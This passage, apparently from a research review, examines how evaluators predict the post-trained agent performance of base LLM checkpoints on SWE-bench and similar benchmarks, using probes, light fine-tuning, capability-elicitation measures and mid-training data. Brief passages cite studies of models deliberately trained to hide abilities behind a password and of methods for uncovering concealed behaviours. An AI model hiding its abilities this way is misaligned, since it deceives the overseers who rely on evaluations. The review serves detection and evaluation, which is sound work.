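| Choose the right test | 1,060 | 42.5% |
| Choose the remedy for a set-up error | 147 | 90.5% |

In one question about the agent's next plan, two options had the same text, "I need to run the script again", but only one counted as correct. This can happen because the wrong options are taken from the agent's later plans, and agents repeat themselves. Another question was about how the developers had processed a dataset, but the official answer was to reinstall a software library.

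The team wrote the audit's criteria with the help of an AI agent and relied largely on software to apply them. It was also assessing a competitor to its own probe. But the duplicate options are plain errors, and even if the true rate were half what the audit found, about a fifth of the questions would be faulty.

Nevertheless, the scores predicted post-trained performance well. On NVIDIA's ten checkpoints, APTBench's software average had a rank correlation of 0.879 with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores, and its research average had 0.903. Both are higher than the 0.867 of NVIDIA's own multiple-choice probe on DeepSWE, in which tests had checked every option. Questions on set-up errors, the type with the highest fault rate, had a correlation of 0.770, while questions about tests, with half that fault rate, had only 0.316.

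Yu and colleagues respond that a faulty question, whatever its correlation, can't show whether a model distinguishes right from wrong answers. They are right, and this matters to anyone who wants to know what a checkpoint can do. But when the goal was only to rank ten checkpoints, checking the questions carefully brought no visible benefit.

The highest of the 21 APTBench correlations, 0.988, matches the best value that any NVIDIA probe reached. It belongs to a score for how many words a model's short answers to research questions in Chinese share with the reference answers, a skill with no obvious connection to fixing bugs in Python. The ten models differ widely in general quality, so many measurements that reflect overall quality will rank them nearly correctly, and the best of 21 will look excellent partly by luck. A probe's high correlation on this group is therefore weak evidence that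 it measures agent ability in particular. NVIDIA's comparison also omits a crude predictor such as model size, which would have shown how easy these ten are to rank.

### Likelihood as a selection test

Outside software, a similar method predicts how well base models will answer open-ended questions after post-training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, present RuDE, a set of 28,683 pairs of answers in medicine, law and finance, creative writing and complex instructions. One language model writes an answer that meets every item on a checklist, then a degraded version of about the same length that breaks between one and five of the items. A second model checks both. The base model's score is the share of pairs in which it finds the better answer more likely:

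score = share of pairs with log p(better | question) > log p(worse | question)

Across 16 base models, RuDE scores correlated above 0.90 with the post-trained versions' results on the original benchmarks. Li and colleagues then trained three of the models in the same way with reinforcement learning on the medical questions. Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as its RuDE score had predicted.

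The scores are harder to interpret because some are below chance. Guessing would give 50% on pairs, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% and several other small models scored below 50% in at least one field. A model that merely lacked judgement would not do worse than guessing. Perhaps the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, in which case the scores again partly measure format. RuDE contains no agent tasks, so its success supports the general idea of testing recognition before production but provides little evidence about software agents.

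Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how much weight the company gave likelihood when choosing a base model. Cursor compared three open models on three tests. One asked factual questions about software libraries, another had the model reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and the third measured the likelihood the model assigned to Cursor's private code. Private code is useful here because no outside model can have trained on it.

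They left out agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change a model's agent skills so much that these scores predicted the final result less well. This agrees with NVIDIA's finding about tests from a cold start.

| Candidate | Library questions (higher is better) | File reconstruction error (lower is better) | Surprise at private code, in millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
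| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, including the one on private code, where Kimi's total was 18% worse. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5 because it was strong in general and ran efficiently on the company's systems. Cursor post-trained only Kimi at full scale, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have made a better agent. The case shows that developers use likelihood as one consideration among several, but it can't show that likelihood picks the right model.

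A smaller experiment in the same report comes closer to that. The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better also earned more reward. This removes the differences between laboratories that complicate NVIDIA's comparison, but it covers only three versions of one model, which are much easier to rank than models from different families.

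### From a ranking to a level

None of these probes directly measures how well a checkpoint will do after post-training. A value of 0.1 bits per byte is not a success rate, and 40% accuracy on a four-way choice does not mean that the agent will fix 40% of bugs. Pass@K from a recorded prefix doesn't directly measure it either, because a stronger model has already completed most of the task.

An evaluator could turn a probe into a forecast by fitting a line through models whose post-trained scores are already public. For bits per byte and SWE-bench Verified, the ordinary correlation is 0.965. Given the spread of the ten scores, the line would typically miss by about four points, and a 95% range for an eleventh model would extend about nine points either way. Such a forecast would be much more informative than a base score of zero. For Terminal-Bench, the correlation is 0.863, the typical miss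 is about 12 points, and the range is about 30 points either way, which would hardly separate a mediocre agent from a very good one.

Those figures assume that the eleventh model resembles the other ten and gets similar post-training. The second assumption is shaky because recipes and harnesses differ so much between laboratories. Some families also have more than one released post-trained model, so a base checkpoint has no single later score to predict. For Kimi K2, Yu and colleagues used Kimi K2 Thinking. They describe their coefficients as indicative and do not claim calibrated prediction. However, when they gave three of the checkpoints identical fine-tuning, the order stayed the same.

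One method does aim at the level. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predict a model's score on an agent benchmark from about a hundred short questions, drawn from 19 ordinary tests of skills such as reasoning, following instructions and calling tools. They take a group of models whose results are known on both sides and choose the questions whose results best track the agent scores. They then fit a weight w for each question, so that the prediction is a weighted sum of the results x:

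predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C

The method was tested on 14 models and four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, by leaving out one model at a time and using the others to predict its score. The average error was under four points, the rank correlation was above 0.80, and the method put about 85% of model pairs in the right order. It costs less than 1% as much as running the agent benchmark.

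PACE has not solved the problem for base checkpoints, because it learns from models that already have agent scores. Its weights link a working agent's answers to short questions with its success on long tasks. A base checkpoint answers short questions worse than its post-trained version will, partly because of format, so applying those weights to its answers would probably give too low a score. Someone could refit the weights using base models' answers and post-trained agent scores, but Song and colleagues did not try this. With a hundred questions and 14 models, there are far more weights than models to fit them to, so the method depends heavily on how the researchers choose the questions and constrain the weights.

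Another reason to expect underestimates is that the coverage principle itself may not fully hold. If post-training only made a base model's good answers more frequent, its average score would rise while the share of tasks it solves at least once in many tries stayed level. Cursor found that both rose throughout the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was learning to reach solutions it had not reached before. They contrast this with earlier studies, in which the best-of-many score stayed flat, but they saw it in a single training run that began after extra pretraining and some fine-tuning. If it holds more widely, a probe that measures what a base checkpoint already finds likely will miss whatever post-training adds.

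## What light fine-tuning reveals

The probes don't change a base checkpoint's parameters, so they can't measure anything that later training adds. With light fine-tuning, an evaluator instead gives every checkpoint the same short course of supervised training, enough to teach it the format and routine of agent work, and then runs the benchmark as usual. ARC Evals recommended something like this after its GPT-4 experiment, and two groups have since tried it on SWE-bench Verified.

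A higher score after light fine-tuning can mean that the training elicited an ability the model already had or that it taught the model a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The starting score can be the same in both cases, because a model that never shows an ability performs like one that lacks it. The difference matters for safety, since people with little data or computing power may be able to elicit an ability that they could not teach.

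### Seventy thousand examples for four models

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of their six base models on the same 70,000 examples. They then ran each fine-tuned model three times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent. The base scores come from eight runs in ASAP, their adapted harness.

| Model | Base pass@1 (%) | Fine-tuned pass@1 (%) | Multiplier | Base pass@8 (%) | Fine-tuned pass@3 (%) |
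|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 1.1 | 56.20 | 53.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 1.1 | 46.60 | 37.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 2.7 | 24.20 | 31.80 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 2.6 | 23.00 | 31.60 |

The order of the models is the same in every column. Four models in random order would match a given ranking one time in 24, so this is mild evidence that the base scores are informative. The bottom two models are so close that their order could easily have been reversed. Qin and colleagues treat the result as a consistency check and don't claim that ASAP fully predicts post-trained performance.

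None of these base scores is at the floor, yet the multipliers differ by more than a factor of two. Applying Gemma's multiplier to Qwen3.5-35B would predict a score of 90%, but it reached 37%. A log-odds shift is safer than a multiplier but does little better here. Log-odds rose by about 1.1 for Gemma and Qwen3-30B and by about 0.15 for the two Qwen3.5 models, so applying Gemma's shift to Qwen3.5-35B would predict 61%.

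The multipliers also combine the effect of fine-tuning with a change in setup. The base models had ASAP's text format, its hints and three steps of a stronger model's work, while the fine-tuned models started on their own in SWE-agent. Base Qwen3.5-35B had solved 24.0% of a 100-task sample without the three-step prefix, and only 4.3% with a prefix but JSON tool calls. The same fine-tuned result would be 1.6 or 8.7 times as high as those scores. The small factor of 1.1 may therefore mean that fine-tuning roughly replaced ASAP's help and added a little more.

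For the two weak models, fine-tuning did more than that. Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B solved 31.8% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, more than the base version solved in eight. But the base version's score was still rising with more attempts, from 7.4% with one to 12.3% with two, 18.4% with four and 24.2% with eight. If it kept gaining about six points with each doubling, it would reach 30% at 16 attempts and pass the fine-tuned model's figure soon after. Fine-tuning may therefore have only made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without adding new ability.

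Gemma's post-trained version scores 52.0%, so fine-tuning on the 70,000 examples closed about a quarter of the gap between the base and post-trained scores. The team did not design the recipe to maximise the score, and a longer one might have closed more of the gap.

### NVIDIA's larger recipe

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base checkpoints on the same internal corpus for 1,000 steps (16.8 billion tokens). They tested them in the same harness with the same settings.

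| Checkpoint | Base, from the task statement (%) | After shared fine-tuning (%) | Public post-trained score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 |

After light fine-tuning, two checkpoints that had both scored zero were 25 points apart. Any multiple of zero is zero, so Qwen's factor of 3.0 could not have predicted the other two models' scores. The order of the three models after fine-tuning matches their order in the public scores and in NVIDIA's probes on SWE-bench Pro trajectories. Three models would match a given order by chance one time in six, and Yu and colleagues interpret the result only as a sign that the trend continues.

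The fine-tuned scores are a much better basis for a forecast than the base scores. Each checkpoint scored 7 to 10 points below its public post-trained score, so adding about nine points to the fine-tuned scores would have predicted all three public scores to within two points. The public scores come from different harnesses, and with only three models the pattern may not hold. Still, it suggests that simple extrapolation can work once a model scores above the floor and the shared training has removed most of the difference in format.

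The forecast would not carry over to another recipe. The same Qwen3.5-35B base checkpoint reached 61.2% with NVIDIA's training and 37.5% with Qin and colleagues'. Part of the gap probably comes from the harness, because even the fully post-trained Qwen scored only 49.4% in SWE-agent, which Qin and colleagues used. NVIDIA's recipe got the base model to 88% of the post-trained model's score in the same set-up, and Qin and colleagues' got it to 76%.

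Whether NVIDIA's recipe counts as light is also debatable. If a recorded task attempt takes about 30,000 tokens, 16.8 billion tokens would hold 560,000 attempts. That's enough to teach a good deal about fixing bugs as well as how to format a tool call. Yu and colleagues don't describe what the corpus contains, so the jump from zero to 53.1% can't show by itself how much Nemotron Super already knew.

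### Levelling models with different training data

The case for a shared recipe rests partly on work outside agent tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the exam questions of MMLU and the school math problems of GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones pretrained with the same amount of compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers suspected that the newer models had seen more text resembling the tests.

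Fine-tuning all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, shrank the gap between old and new models to half a point on both tests. Older models gained far more than newer ones, often rising ten points or more from chance level.

To check the explanation, the researchers took only older models and gave some of them a round of the same training. This recreated the gap, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further training of both groups closed it again. The researchers also found two other tests on which old and new models did equally well, and rewrote them in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then scored higher. Since the questions had not changed, familiarity with the format is a better explanation than memorised answers.

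The agent results are similar. The two Qwen3.5 models, whose pretraining may have included agent-like text, gained about three points each from the 70,000 examples, while Qwen3-30B and Gemma gained about 12. If so, a base score partly measures how much similar training a model has already had.

After fine-tuning, the 56 models' scores still rose closely with pretraining compute. Larger models may have had more ability for fine-tuning to uncover, or they may learn faster from the same examples. The same two explanations are possible for Nano and Super. Comparing final scores can't separate the explanations, so researchers have looked at how much training the gain requires.

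### Measuring how much the training had to supply

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of this in bits, which they call excess description length. Training runs through n examples in order. Before each update, the model predicts the next answer, and its loss ℓ records how surprised it was. After training, the researchers measure the final model's average loss on new examples, L_test. The measure adds up how much worse the model was at each point than it finally became:

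EDL = Σ (ℓ before example i − L_test)

Suppose two models both begin at 2 bits of loss per example and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 after ten examples, so its total loss above the final level is 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. The other improves in a straight line, averaging 0.75 bits above the final level, for a total of 750 bits. The first model needed a fiftieth of the information, so it probably already had the ability and lacked only a hint about when to use it.

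*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies the measure to real models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of the best performance a model could reach. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, none of which is an agent task.

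Applying the measure to agent trajectories would take some care. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format causes its own early drop in loss, separate from any gain in ability. A base checkpoint learning to write tool calls would show this drop whether or not it could fix a bug. Donoway and colleagues also show that structure found only in rare inputs adds little to the total. Because the step that solves a task is one among many in a trajectory, the measure could mostly reflect how quickly a model learns routine steps such as listing files.

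### Training a handful of parameters

Limiting how much of a model training can change also limits what training can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) fine-tunes only a few randomly chosen parameters and freezes the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Between those points, the share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

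The small parameter counts are strong evidence that the ability was already there. A parameter holds at most 32 bits in the usual formats, so 100 of them can hold no more than 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of plain text. That is too little to teach reading comprehension, but it could be enough to select among behaviors the model already has. The 95% result is weaker evidence because 10,000 parameters can hold 40 kilobytes, as much as a long essay, which leaves room for some teaching.

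According to the study, the pattern holds across task formats and domains, model sizes and families, and reasoning models. Its abstract does not name individual tasks or mention agents or tool use, so it does not establish that training 100 parameters could lift a checkpoint from zero to half of its post-trained score on SWE-bench Verified. The closest result on agent tasks involves no training. When Qin and colleagues replaced JSON with their mixed format, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 4.3% to 33.0% on the 100-task sample, closing about 44% of the gap to the public post-trained score of 69.2%. It is unknown whether a tiny amount of training would produce as large a gain in checkpoints that fail in every format.

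The same training can improve reasoning in one model but not in a smaller one from the same family. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out solutions. If 29 examples could teach reasoning from scratch, the smaller models should have gained too, so the 32B model must have had most of the ability before this training. Unlike a base model, however, it had already been instruction-tuned.

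Models' internal activity also gives some support for this view. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares several models that different groups fine-tuned from one base model, Llama 2 13B. For abilities such as mathematics and science in a given language, it identifies the 1% of internal channels whose activity stands out most. These channels overlapped across the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweighted structure from pretraining. But a skill learned during fine-tuning could also use existing channels, so the overlap doesn't prove that the base model could already do the task.

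The agent experiments lack a control that would settle more. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one for a related problem, finding out whether a model has a behaviour that its makers have concealed. The method trains a random fraction p of the parameters for 100 steps and scores the model every ten steps. It then divides the score by that of a copy with all parameters trainable:

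R = score with fraction p ÷ score with all parameters

Researchers can repeat the fine-tuning on control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If the suspect model learns much faster than the controls, it probably had the behaviour beforehand. For agent tasks, a suitable control would be a base model of Nemotron Super's size that had seen almost no code. If NVIDIA's recipe also raised that model to 40%, most of Super's 53.1% would come from the recipe. If the control stayed near zero, the recipe must have built on programming ability from pretraining. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report such a control.

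### What reinforcement learning adds

Full post-training usually continues with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether this stage can give a model abilities it lacked. Yu and colleagues built their probes on the view that it mostly can't. They take the coverage principle from a 2026 conference paper of that name by Fan Chen and colleagues. They also cite Yang Yue and colleagues, who argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model can already sample.

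The argument depends on pass@k. A base model might solve one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 95% but drops the second to zero, the average success rate rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Fang Wu and colleagues, reports a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1, but with many samples the trained models lost more correct solutions than they gained.

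If this holds generally, a base model's pass@k at very large k would be a rough ceiling on its score after post-training. Evaluators could then infer that a base checkpoint that failed thousands of times would be unlikely to become a good agent.

Agent results don't fit such a ceiling. Yu and colleagues report that base models typically solve no agent task from start to finish even with very many attempts, yet some post-trained versions of these models solve about four in five. In ASAP the base models do solve tasks, but the ceiling still looks doubtful for one of them, MiMo-V2.5. Its post-trained version solves 74.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt on average, while eight attempts by the base version together solve 59.4%. For Qwen3.5-35B, the figures are 49.4% and 56.2%, which are consistent with a ceiling. The harnesses differ, and the base models might catch up with many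 more attempts. Post-training also includes much more than reinforcement learning, so MiMo's gain may have come from supervised examples.

When Cursor trained Composer 2, the best-of-many score rose along with the average. This is more direct evidence against pure sharpening, although it comes from a single run.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because much of the evidence for sharpening comes from mathematics. A model answers a maths problem in one piece of text, and the grader usually checks only a short final answer, which the model can sometimes get right by luck or faulty reasoning. Hundreds of samples are then enough to find most of what the model can do. An agent task needs many correct actions in a row. In the chain model, with independent steps, a base model that gets half its steps right would solve a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. Training that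 raised the step rate to 97% would raise the task success rate to 54%. This counts as sharpening at the level of steps, because the base model already took each correct action half the time, but an evaluator who scored only whole tasks could sample the base model for weeks without seeing a success.

The narrower claim, that post-training raises the probability of actions already likely under the base model, could therefore carry over from mathematics to agents, but a ceiling estimated by sampling whole attempts does not. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting their samples just before the decisive step.

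Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reinforce. If the only reward is for passing the tests, a checkpoint that fails every attempt always scores zero, and training has no basis for favouring one attempt over another. Developers avoid this by fine-tuning first, as Cursor did, or by giving partial credit. After fine-tuning, the model that enters reinforcement learning is no longer the base checkpoint, so even if reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, those can include abilities gained in fine-tuning.

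### Three grades of latent ability

Latent abilities differ in what it takes to bring them out. In the mildest case, a better prompt or harness is enough. This was true of Qwen3.5-35B's programming ability when the model scored 4.3% with JSON. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park et al., 2024) reports something similar on toy datasets, where generative models acquired abilities during training before simple prompts could elicit them.

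A score of zero with one prompt only limits the success rate of that model with that prompt in that harness, to about 0.6% if there were 500 attempts. If the model also fails in several formats that suit base models, with a worked prefix, the evaluator can fairly conclude that ordinary prompting won't bring the ability out, but the model may still have it. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide known abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-generation task. Base models aren't deliberately trained to hide abilities, but the result is a reason not to rely on prompts for tasks where the model must write code.

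Other abilities appear only after light fine-tuning. Nano and Super are the best examples among NVIDIA's zero scores, though they may have learned part of what they showed from the 16.8 billion training tokens. They might also have scored above zero in ASAP, in which case some of their ability would belong in the milder group. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, divides elicitation in much the same way, separating prompting a model that follows instructions from fine-tuning a model on the particular dangerous task.

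A zero after light fine-tuning is much more informative than a zero before it, provided that the model can now operate the harness, which the evaluator can check by counting readable tool calls and non-empty patches. If those counts are normal and the model still solves nothing, format can't explain the failure, and the ability is probably out of reach for anyone using a similar amount of similar data. Another recipe could still succeed, since the 24-point gap between Qwen's two fine-tuned scores shows how much can depend on the recipe and the harness. An evaluator should therefore read the result as a lower limit on what light fine-tuning can reach.

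The remaining abilities appear only after full post-training. Gemma scored 18.7% after the 70,000 examples and 52.0% in its released form, and the developers may have added some of the ability behind that difference. Calling it latent in the base checkpoint is a loose use of the word, though a benchmark score can't show how much of it was already there. A base model's zero doesn't rule out any of these abilities. A zero after light fine-tuning makes a high final score less likely, but no published experiment has put such a checkpoint through full post-training to see how often a high score follows. A zero after full post-training does rule out the ability for that model with that developer's methods, at least until someone finds a better harness or trains it further.

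Neither group has published an ASAP run or a result after light fine-tuning for DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Nemotron Ultra, three of the five checkpoints that scored zero. Their post-trained scores of 71% to 81% show that the full post-training process worked. We cannot tell from the zeros whether a new prompt would have uncovered most of that ability or whether it required all of that post-training.

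## Agent data in pretraining and the base score

Some base checkpoints have been trained on recordings of agents at work, which can change their scores by tens of points. The most detailed evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who pretrained a model and tested it at intervals with ASAP, their adapted harness.

### One pretraining run at nine checkpoints

The model has 30 billion parameters and was pretrained in five stages. Stage 1 used general text. In stage 2, the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and switched to a higher-quality mixture that included question-and-answer and instruction-following text. In stage 3, they added agent trajectories and lengthened the training texts from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. In stages 4 and 5, they kept the trajectories and lengthened the texts to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

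The team tested a checkpoint from the end of every stage and, in the first four stages, one from two-thirds of the way through. Every checkpoint attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times. For comparison, the team combined the model's results on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, such as MMLU, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, into one score. The last two columns show how much each score changed over the final third of a stage.

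| Stage | Text length (tokens) | Trajectories | ASAP pass@1 at end (%) | ASAP change (points) | Conventional change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | No | not given | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 8,000 | No | 10.15 | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 27.30 | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 128,000 | Yes | 29.95 | +1.10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 256,000 | Yes | 30.65 | not given | not given |

Pass@1 nearly tripled during stage 3. About three-quarters of that gain came in the first two-thirds of the stage, by which point the score had reached 22.95%. Stages 4 and 5 together added only 3.35 points.

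The conventional score hardly moved in the final thirds of stages 1, 3 and 4. It rose most in stage 2, whose data the team chose to improve knowledge, reasoning and coding. Qin and colleagues conclude that ASAP is much more sensitive than conventional tests to gains in agent ability. The two smallest ASAP gains, in stages 2 and 4, only weakly support this conclusion, because chance could shift the difference between two checkpoints by about 1.3 points either way if this model's results vary from run to run as much as Qwen3.5-35B's did. The comparison also omits the first two-thirds of stage 3, when most of the agent gain occurred.

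### How the model's behaviour changed

The share of turns that the harness could parse rose from 88.81% at the end of stage 1 to 99.41% at the end of stage 2, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. The model had not yet trained on any trajectories, so question-and-answer and instruction-following text and ASAP's worked prefix were evidently enough for it to learn the format.

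The chance of getting ten calls in a row right rose about sevenfold in stage 2, yet at the end of that stage only 36.33% of attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and only 10.15% solved the task. This suggests that format was not the main obstacle, because otherwise the score should have risen sharply.

In stage 3 the share of attempts with an applicable patch rose to 63.88%, and the model ran tests in 65.64% of attempts. It also got stuck repeating commands much less often. Qin and colleagues report that the model made "autonomous" source edits in 42.86% of attempts. That category must be narrower than it sounds, since more attempts than that ended with an applicable patch.

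The patches also got better. About 28% of the applicable patches solved the task at the end of stage 2 and about 43% at the end of stage 3, close to the 44% for non-empty patches from base Qwen3.5-35B. If the model had produced as many applicable patches as it did at the end of stage 3, but with the stage 2 success rate, it would have scored about 18%. More patches therefore explain a little under half of the 17-point gain, and better patches explain the rest.

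### Trajectories or longer texts

Stage 3 introduced the trajectories and the longer texts together, so this run cannot separate their effects. Text length could matter a great deal in ASAP, because a single command can output up to 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, about three times the length of the texts in stage 2. To run the earlier checkpoints, the team had to use YaRN, a method for extending a model beyond the text length it was trained on. Some of those checkpoints' failures may therefore come from difficulty with long logs rather than an inability to fix bugs.

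*daVinci-Dev* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the trajectories. The team mid-trained two of Alibaba's older base models, Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters, on two kinds of data. One was 68.6 billion tokens of GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each was arranged as an issue, the relevant files and then the edits, with no tool use or test results. The other was about 74,000 trajectories from GLM-4.6 working in SWE-agent, three-quarters of which had ended in failed tests. The team excluded pull requests from repositories that appear in SWE-bench Verified.

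The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, directly after mid-training and after fine-tuning on the successful trajectories. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Mid-training data | 32B before fine-tuning (%) | 32B after (%) | 72B before fine-tuning (%) | 72B after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.0 | – | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | – | 52.9 | – | 56.5 |
| All pull requests | – | 54.1 | – | 58.2 |
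| Trajectories | 43.7 | – | 47.1 | – |
| Trajectories and Python pull requests | 49.9 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| Trajectories and all pull requests | – | 56.1 | – | 58.5 |

With trajectories in the mixture, the 72B model solved about half of the tasks without any fine-tuning. According to the paper, the models could work as agents before fine-tuning only if the mixture included trajectories. The paper does not give scores for the other mixtures, so those scores may have been zero or just very low.

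After fine-tuning, the difference almost disappears. The 72B model scored 56.5% with Python pull requests alone and 57.8% with trajectories added. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint without trajectories could hardly work as an agent, while the one with them solved 54.8% of the tasks, so a test at that stage would not have shown how close their final scores would be.

The trajectories are the most likely cause of the ability in this experiment, because the pull-request samples were also up to 32,000 tokens long and did not produce it. Trajectories are probably also the main cause of the jump in Qin and colleagues' stage 3, though the longer texts may account for some of it, since their model started from a much shorter length limit.

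It is debatable whether the *daVinci-Dev* checkpoints whose mid-training included trajectories still count as base models. The team repeated the successful trajectories during mid-training, which brought the agent data to about 4.5 billion tokens. Fine-tuning made five passes over 0.7 billion tokens, or 3.5 billion in all, and used some of the same trajectories. The two stages differed mainly in their learning rates and in that mid-training also taught the model to predict tool outputs. The agent data in mid-training was about a quarter of the 16.8 billion tokens in the shared fine-tuning recipe that Yu and colleagues used.

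### Mid-training scores taken after fine-tuning

Most studies of mid-training report agent scores only after fine-tuning. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang and colleagues mid-trained the same 72B Qwen2.5 model on about 150 billion tokens. About 70 billion came from pull requests, and the rest was 20 billion tokens of synthetic agent interactions and reasoning, repeated four times.

The benefit depends on how much fine-tuning follows. The *daVinci-Dev* team compared the models after fine-tuning on a small public set of trajectories (0.11 billion tokens) and on its own larger set:

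| 72B model | After small set (%) | After larger set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-Dev | about 46 | 56.2 |
| daVinci-Dev, pull requests only | 46.4 | 58.2 |

Kimi-Dev's advantage of about eight points disappears with the larger set. The comparison is imperfect because the team estimated the 46% from a chart, and the version that scored 56.2% had also been through reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that mid-training and fine-tuning can partly substitute for each other. Singhal and colleagues also say Kimi-Dev needs far fewer fine-tuning tokens than the raw base model to reach the same agent performance.

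Singhal and colleagues ran a more direct test of agent data on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. They mid-trained one copy for 100 billion tokens on a mixture that was about a tenth agent trajectories, and another copy on the mixture without them. Both copies trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Every score below was measured after the same 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

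| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands (%) | SWE-bench Verified, mean of six harnesses (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 48.1 | 22.9 |
| Without trajectories | 60.5 | 49.9 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | 63.5 | 59.8 | 25.1 |

Longer texts and more software data added less than a point in OpenHands, and the trajectories added another three. Singhal and colleagues warn that each comparison is a single run, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The gain across six harnesses is larger and more convincing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the score rose from 42.1% without mid-training to 61.1% with trajectories. The trajectories came from more than ten agent programs, which may have helped the model work in a wider range of harnesses, but the experiment did not test whether that variety mattered.

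More mid-training brought smaller gains. In a separate run that started from a long-context version of Lightning, 500 billion tokens raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 60.7% to 64.5%, and most of the gain came in the first 100 billion. On the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, 280 billion tokens raised the same score from 72.9% to 74.3%. The DeepSWE score rose from 11.7% to 15.7%, but the SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual scores fell by one or two points.

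Singhal and colleagues also ran tests before fine-tuning, but none was a full agent task. One test, LoCoDiff, gives a model the history of changes to a file and requires it to write out the final version exactly. Lightning reproduced none of the 198 files before mid-training, 21.5% after 100 billion tokens and 26.8% after 500 billion.

Most of that improvement came from file-change histories. In two shorter runs of 10 billion tokens each, the model trained on a mixture that was half file-change histories rebuilt 29.8% of the files, while the model trained without them rebuilt 1.3%. A relatively small amount of suitable data raised the model's score above the floor, but test scores before fine-tuning did not track later agent scores closely enough to guide the team's choice of recipe.

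### Why Qwen scored above zero

Qwen3.5 scored 20.2% and was the only one of the six base checkpoints Yu and colleagues tested to score above zero. They attribute its score more to familiarity with agent-formatted interaction than to coding ability, but they did not test this explanation.

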